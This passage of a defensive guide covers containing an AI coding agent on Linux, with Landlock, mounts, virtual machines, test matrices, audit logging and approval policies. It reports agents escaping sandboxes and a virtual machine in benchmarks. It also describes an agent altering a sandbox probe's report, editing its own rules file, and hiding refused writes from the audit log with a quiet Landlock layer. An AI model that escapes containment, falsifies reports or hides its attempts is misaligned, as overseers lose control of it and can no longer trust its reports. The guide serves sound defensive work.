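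The failures at the harder levels are already out of date. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and revised the paper within two months, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 2.5 million in the first test, so part of the improvement may come from the longer runs. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of the model's failed attempts, which would attract attention on a real system.

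The benchmark shows that Ana can't assume a published flaw is too difficult for an agent to use. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to try repeatedly. The benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained machine, because every scenario contains a weakness, the agent is told to escape, and nobody is watching.

The configuration mistakes are the easiest to fix. They include writable host directories and access to Docker's service, which would undermine Ana's launcher as well as a container. To protect the kernel itself, she should install updates promptly and block system calls that her tools don't need. Landlock's rules for namespaces and capabilities also help, but Salaün warns that restricting only one of the two still lets a process reach more of the kernel's code. Some programs, including web browsers controlled by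 tests, create namespaces for their own sandboxes and may need an exception.

These measures make an escape less likely, but the agent and Ana's other programs still share one kernel. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Even with full control of that kernel, the agent has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, or through a device or service that the virtual machine shares with the host. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

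In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that a newer model had escaped from a virtual machine. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) concluded that a virtual machine alone may not contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

How much isolation Ana needs depends on what the agent might try and on what she would lose:

| Boundary | What the agent would have to defeat | When to choose it |
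|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, with Landlock, bubblewrap or a container | The kernel or a mistake in the configuration | Supervised work on a trusted project, where the agent's own mistakes are the main concern |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor or something it shares with the host | Unattended work, or repositories from strangers |
| Separate computer | Another machine on the network, or a person who brings its files back | Agents that search for security flaws, or data that must not leak under any circumstances |

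For everyday work on the shop, an up-to-date shared kernel is a reasonable choice, because an agent rarely finds a kernel exploit by accident and the restriction takes little time. If Ana leaves the agent unattended with code from strangers, a virtual machine is worth the extra work, because someone else may be choosing the agent's actions.

A separate computer helps only if it is isolated. It should contain no keys or files that Ana cares about, have its own restricted network, and start from a clean installation for each job. If it can log in to her laptop, an agent that takes it over may be able to log in too.

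Ana should keep the write rules inside whichever boundary she chooses. If a virtual machine shares the shop's directory with her laptop, her laptop's editor still reads the files that the agent changes. The hypervisor doesn't check what those files contain, so `.agent/` and `.git/hooks` still need the same protection inside the virtual machine.

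## Checking that the restriction holds and keeping it in place

Ana's launcher can work on her laptop but protect much less on a colleague's older machine, without any error message. Landlock gained its features over many kernel versions, and programs that use it usually skip any feature the running kernel lacks.

### Best effort and failing closed

The sample code in Salaün's guide follows the best-effort approach that he recommends to application developers. It checks the kernel's Landlock ABI version and drops the rights that this version doesn't support. If Landlock is unavailable, it prints a message and returns success. A launcher that copied this pattern could then start an unrestricted agent.

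Salaün also warns most developers not to check for individual Landlock bugs, because they might switch off the whole sandbox over a small unfixed bug. This warning is compatible with failing closed, as in Ana's launcher, which doesn't start the agent if it finds the restriction too weak.

Best effort is right when the program would run without the restriction, and failing closed is right when someone allows the program to run only because of the restriction. Ana's launcher needs some of each, because some features of Landlock are essential to her rules and others are conveniences:

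| Landlock feature | Since | What the launcher should do without it |
|---|---|---|
| File rules | ABI 1 | Stop |
| Control over truncation | ABI 3 | Stop |
| Rules for TCP and UDP ports | ABI 4 and ABI 10 | Use a separate network namespace, or stop |
| Limits on signals and abstract sockets | ABI 6 | Stop |
| Logging for programs that start later | ABI 7 | Continue with a warning |
| Restricting all threads at once | ABI 8 | Continue, because the child has only one thread |
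| Control over named sockets | ABI 9 | Mount empty directories over the sockets, or stop |
| Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call | ABI 11 | Set the flag in a separate step |
| Rules for capabilities and namespaces | ABI 12 | Continue with a warning |

*Sandlock* sets a single cutoff at ABI 6, which is easier to explain and test. It also has a `check` command that reports which features the machine supports.

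Upgrading the kernel doesn't add restrictions to an existing launcher. Landlock denies only the rights that a program lists, so that a system update can't break applications. If Ana upgrades from ABI 6 to ABI 9, the agent can still connect to named sockets until she adds that right to her ruleset. She should review the launcher after a kernel upgrade as well as before moving it to an older machine.

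If Landlock is unavailable, the error code shows whether the kernel was built without it or it is switched off. If it is switched off, an administrator can add `landlock` to the list of security modules in the boot settings and restart. The kernel log should then contain the line "landlock: Up and running".

### A test table for the shop

The ABI version doesn't show whether Ana's rules are correct, so she also has to attempt the forbidden writes. She should do this in a disposable copy of the shop under a test account with the same directory layout, because any write the rules fail to block will damage a file.

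Her rule names three places where writes must fail: the home directory outside the shop, `.agent/` and `.git/hooks`. The table gives the error she should expect for six operations, given her Landlock rules and read-only mounts:

| Operation | Home directory outside the shop | `.agent/` and `.git/hooks` | `src/` in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file | Permission denied | Read-only file system | Succeeds |
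| Empty a file | Permission denied | Read-only file system | Succeeds |
| Create a file | Permission denied | Read-only file system | Succeeds |
| Delete a file | Permission denied | Read-only file system | Succeeds |
| Rename a file in the same directory | Permission denied | Read-only file system | Succeeds |
| Move a file in from elsewhere in the shop | Permission denied | Invalid cross-device link | Succeeds |

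After a cross-device error, `mv` tries to copy the file, and the copy should fail with the read-only error.

Ana then repeats each operation by four routes:

- the harness's own file tool
- a shell command
- a script that the agent writes in one step and runs in another
- a grandchild process, which a program started by that script starts in turn

Trying six operations in three places by four routes takes 72 checks. If Ana restricts only the agent's commands, the 18 checks that use the file tool test the harness's permission rules, and the other 54 test the kernel. If the file tool can't perform an operation, such as renaming, she should record that check as "not applicable" rather than as a pass.

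A launcher that blocked every write would pass all 72 checks, so Ana also needs the 24 in the last column, where the same operations must succeed by the same routes. She should also run the tests, install a package and make a commit, since these jobs write to places she may have forgotten.

Ana should judge each check by looking at the files from outside the restriction. An error message isn't enough, because a blocked operation can still leave something behind. When ActPlane blocked the creation of a file, for example, an empty file remained. A write can also fail for a reason unrelated to the restriction, such as a misspelt path, so Ana first runs all the checks without the restriction, and every operation should succeed.

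A few cases don't fit the grid but have caused trouble in real sandboxes:

- `.agent/` doesn't exist when the session starts, and the agent tries to create it.
- The agent tries to rename `.git`.
- A symbolic link in the workspace points to a file outside it.
- A background process keeps writing after the harness has exited.

Ana should use a fixed test program for the three routes that run commands, because a model asked to attempt forbidden writes may refuse or try something else. The security consultancy ControlPlane has a ready-made one, *sandbox-probe*, which runs inside a sandbox and lists what it can reach. To test an agent's sandbox, the user asks the agent to run the program. The agent could alter the report before passing it on, and ControlPlane acknowledges that the tool doesn't protect against this. The tool's fast mode also skips large directories, so it can miss sockets in them.

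### What ten checks can show

*Sandlock* reports ten checks of its own sandbox:

| Subject | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 4 | Refused outside the permitted directories, allowed inside them |
| Connecting to a host | 2 | Refused for an unlisted host, allowed for a listed one |
| A private directory in a pipeline | 2 | Unreadable for the stage without access, readable for the other |
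| Limits on processes and memory | 2 | Both limits enforced |

All ten tests gave the expected result. One strength of the set is that it pairs most refusals with a similar action that must succeed. The results show that the sandbox was active and the basic rules worked on the researchers' machine.

The ten checks can't support a claim such as "blocks 100% of forbidden writes", because they aren't a random sample of what agents do and repeating a deterministic check gives the same answer each time. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to rename, truncate or link a file, which are the operations where Landlock's rules are most complicated. Ana's 72 checks have the same limitation, since they cover only the ways of writing that she thought of, and a hostile agent may find another.

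Both sets are most useful when their results are compared over time, because if a check that used to pass now fails, something has changed. Ana should rerun her set after any update to the kernel, the harness, the launcher or the policy, and at least monthly if the harness updates itself.

Every launch should include a shorter check. After the child process applies the restriction and before it starts the agent, it can try to create a file in each of the three forbidden places. If any attempt succeeds, the child deletes the file and exits. This takes almost no time and detects a mount that failed or a rule that someone deleted.

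### Reading a denial

A program that the kernel refuses receives an error code, which it may print, reword or ignore. The common codes are ambiguous:

| Message | Possible causes in Ana's setup |
|---|---|
| Permission denied | A Landlock file rule, Landlock's control over named sockets, or ordinary file permissions |
| Read-only file system | A read-only mount |
| Invalid cross-device link | A move between two mounts, or a move that Landlock refuses because the file would gain rights |
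| Operation not permitted | Landlock's limits on signals, abstract sockets or capabilities, or a seccomp filter |

The harness can help by recognising these errors. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* describes a helper for Claude Code that searches a command's output for four typical sandbox failures, such as a blocked connection to Docker's socket, and prints a pointer to the matching page of a troubleshooting guide. Such hints are worth adding because agents comply far more often when a denial comes with an explanation.

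Ana can get a more exact answer from the Linux audit system, which records security events. When Landlock refuses a request, it can write an audit record that identifies the domain that refused it and the cause, as Salaün explains in the guide for administrators. Landlock has let programs control these records since ABI 7.

The default log would mislead Ana, however, because it would omit everything the agent tries and is refused. Landlock logs refusals only while a process is still running the program that applied the restriction, and Ana's launcher applies the restriction before starting the agent. Salaün reasons that a program should know its own behaviour but may not know that of the programs it starts. To log the agent's refusals, the launcher has to set the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON`.

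Salaün recommends this flag only when all the programs are likely to stay within the restriction, because many harmless records can hide an important one. Build tools often try to write in places where they don't need to. Since ABI 10, Ana can mark a path as quiet, so that Landlock denies writes there without logging them. She should do this only for specific paths she has already investigated.

Even with the flag, the audit log omits refused writes to `.git/hooks`, because the read-only mount blocks them rather than Landlock. An administrator can log these with a separate audit rule for system calls that fail with the read-only error. The agent can also hide attempts that Landlock refuses by adding its own Landlock layer that refuses the same paths and marks them as quiet. This gains it no access, and Landlock's tracepoints, a debugging interface for administrators, still report the attempts.

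Once Ana knows which program tried to write where, she can usually distinguish a broken build from a forbidden act:

| Refused write | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| npm, to its cache in the home directory | The tool needs a cache | Give the agent a separate cache |
| Git, to `.git/config` during a push | Git wants to record the remote branch | Make the setting by hand after the session |
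| An install script, to `.bashrc` | Some installers add themselves to the shell's settings, as does some malware | Read the script before deciding |
| A shell command, to `.agent/settings.json` | The agent is trying to change its own rules | Stop the session and read the conversation |

After a refused write, a build tool typically fails in the same way each time it retries. If three different programs try to change the same file, the agent is looking for a way around the rule, perhaps only to finish the task.

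### Running a refused command again without the restriction

Suppose `npm install` fails because it can't write to its cache in Ana's home directory, and the harness offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. The command only needs write access to one more directory, but rerunning it this way would give all of Ana's rights to it and to the install scripts of every package it downloads.

The offer is also badly timed, because Ana wants the build to finish and the sandbox appears to be the obstacle. The prompt shows her the command's text but not what its scripts will do. NVIDIA warns that frequent requests habituate users to approving risky actions without reviewing them. Most of Anthropic's testers likewise let a dangerous command through.

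NVIDIA recommends that users approve each instance of an action that breaks the sandbox's limits, and states that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." The code behind an approved command can change, as with `npm test`.

Asking every time, though, produces more prompts and therefore more habituation. To limit this, NVIDIA treats manual approval as an infrequent fallback for cases that nobody anticipated, and doesn't allow it at all for the most sensitive files. If Ana approves the same exception every day, her policy is missing a rule. In the npm case, she would set up a separate cache and start a new session.

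Ana should read the rare command that needs her full rights, such as one that installs a system package, and then run it herself in a separate terminal. That lets her leave the harness's option to rerun commands without restrictions switched off. A team that keeps the option can at least make its use conspicuous. Apache Magpie prints a bold red banner whenever the model sends a request to run a command outside the sandbox. The banner doesn't block anything, so its effect will probably fade as users get used to it.

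The strongest protection against a tired approval is to restrict the whole agent, because the launcher's rules then apply whatever Ana clicks.

### Who may change the policy

NVIDIA proposes a policy with four tiers. For the shop, they could look like this:

| Tier | Example | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Access that is always forbidden outside the workspace | Writing to `.bashrc` | Nobody during a session, even by approving a prompt |
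| Free access inside the workspace, except to configuration files | Editing `src/cart.js` | No exception needed |
| Specific permitted operations outside the workspace | Using a separate npm cache | Ana, by editing the policy between sessions |
| Everything else, refused by default | Writing to another project | Ana, case by case |

NVIDIA wants the first tier set for the whole organisation, so that individual users can't override it. Kernel rules fixed at launch don't allow the case-by-case approval in the last tier, so Ana would have to start a new session with a wider policy.

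On her own laptop, Ana can keep the policy file with the launcher in `/home/ana/.config`, where the agent can't write. An unrestricted program running as `ana` can still write there, so on a shared or managed machine the file should be owned by root and stored outside every home directory.

On a build server, the policy must not come from the repository that the server is building. Otherwise anyone who proposes a change to the code can also propose weaker rules for testing it. A project may include a list of requested writable directories, but an administrator should copy the approved entries into the real policy.

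Exceptions tend to accumulate because people add them when a build fails and have no reason to remove them later. Each exception should have a comment giving its reason and an expiry date. If nobody can say which tool needs a directory, Ana can remove its entry and rerun the permitted jobs from her test set.

### Grading a product's strength

A buyer who is comparing several products can't run every check on each of them. Fahmy, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, offers a common scale for a first comparison. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength from 0 to 4:

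| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces the rule | An agent with all of Ana's rights |
| 1, cooperative | The restricted process can ignore or reverse the rule | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces the rule, and its operator can change it | A filtering proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
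| 4, structural | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A Git token that stays with the proxy |

The difference between 1 and 2 is the most useful part because product descriptions often blur it. A vendor can truthfully advertise a network filter even if any program can avoid it by opening its own connection.

The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, also limits a layer's score to 1 if the product has an escape hatch, meaning a way to run without the restriction. Fahmy gives Claude Code a 3 for files even though its agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. This is probably because the guide also scores each product on its best configuration. The score may therefore describe a setup that few users have.

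The strength score also doesn't measure which processes a rule covers or whether it covers the right files. Ana's first Landlock ruleset, without the mounts, would score a 3 and still leave `.git/hooks` writable. Fahmy suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer, which assumes that the products work together. Bubblewrap, for example, probably doesn't work inside a Landlock restriction.

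Most of the published scores rest on little evidence. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the vendor Coder, points out that nearly all of them come from reading documentation. The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review. Fahmy lists an agent from the company Stakpak among his projects, and the taxonomy scores a Stakpak product, so someone independent should check that score.

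The taxonomy comes with a test program, `ast-probe`, which runs inside a sandbox and calculates a score for each layer. It tests file access by opening files for writing and closing them unchanged, so it is safe to run on a working machine. However, it can't replace Ana's checks for deleting and renaming files, and it can't detect monitoring from outside the sandbox.

TechRadar notes that the scale has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails and does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. If her sandbox fails, Ana needs a way to stop the whole process tree, cancel the Git token and restore the shop from a backup. She should practise this once, because a backup she has never restored may not work.

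### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should ask for evidence from the actual machine and configuration, because a product's documentation describes what the product can do, not how someone has set it up.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which processes does the restriction cover? | Results for all four routes, plus attempts from a harness hook and an MCP server |
| What happens if the mechanism is missing? | A launch on a test machine with Landlock disabled, which must end before the agent starts |
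| Do forbidden writes fail and permitted ones succeed? | The 72 and 24 results, with the state of the files checked from outside |
| Can any command run without the restriction? | The setting that disables reruns, the list of exempt commands, and a failed attempt to use a rerun |
| Who can weaken the policy? | The owner and permissions of the policy, launcher and harness files, and a failed attempt to change each from inside |
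| Would anyone notice an attempt? | A deliberate forbidden write, its log record, and the time until a person saw it |
| Do the results still apply? | The date of the last test and the versions of the kernel, harness, launcher and policy at that time |
| What if the restriction fails? | The record of a practice run in which someone stopped the agent, cancelled its credentials and restored the files |
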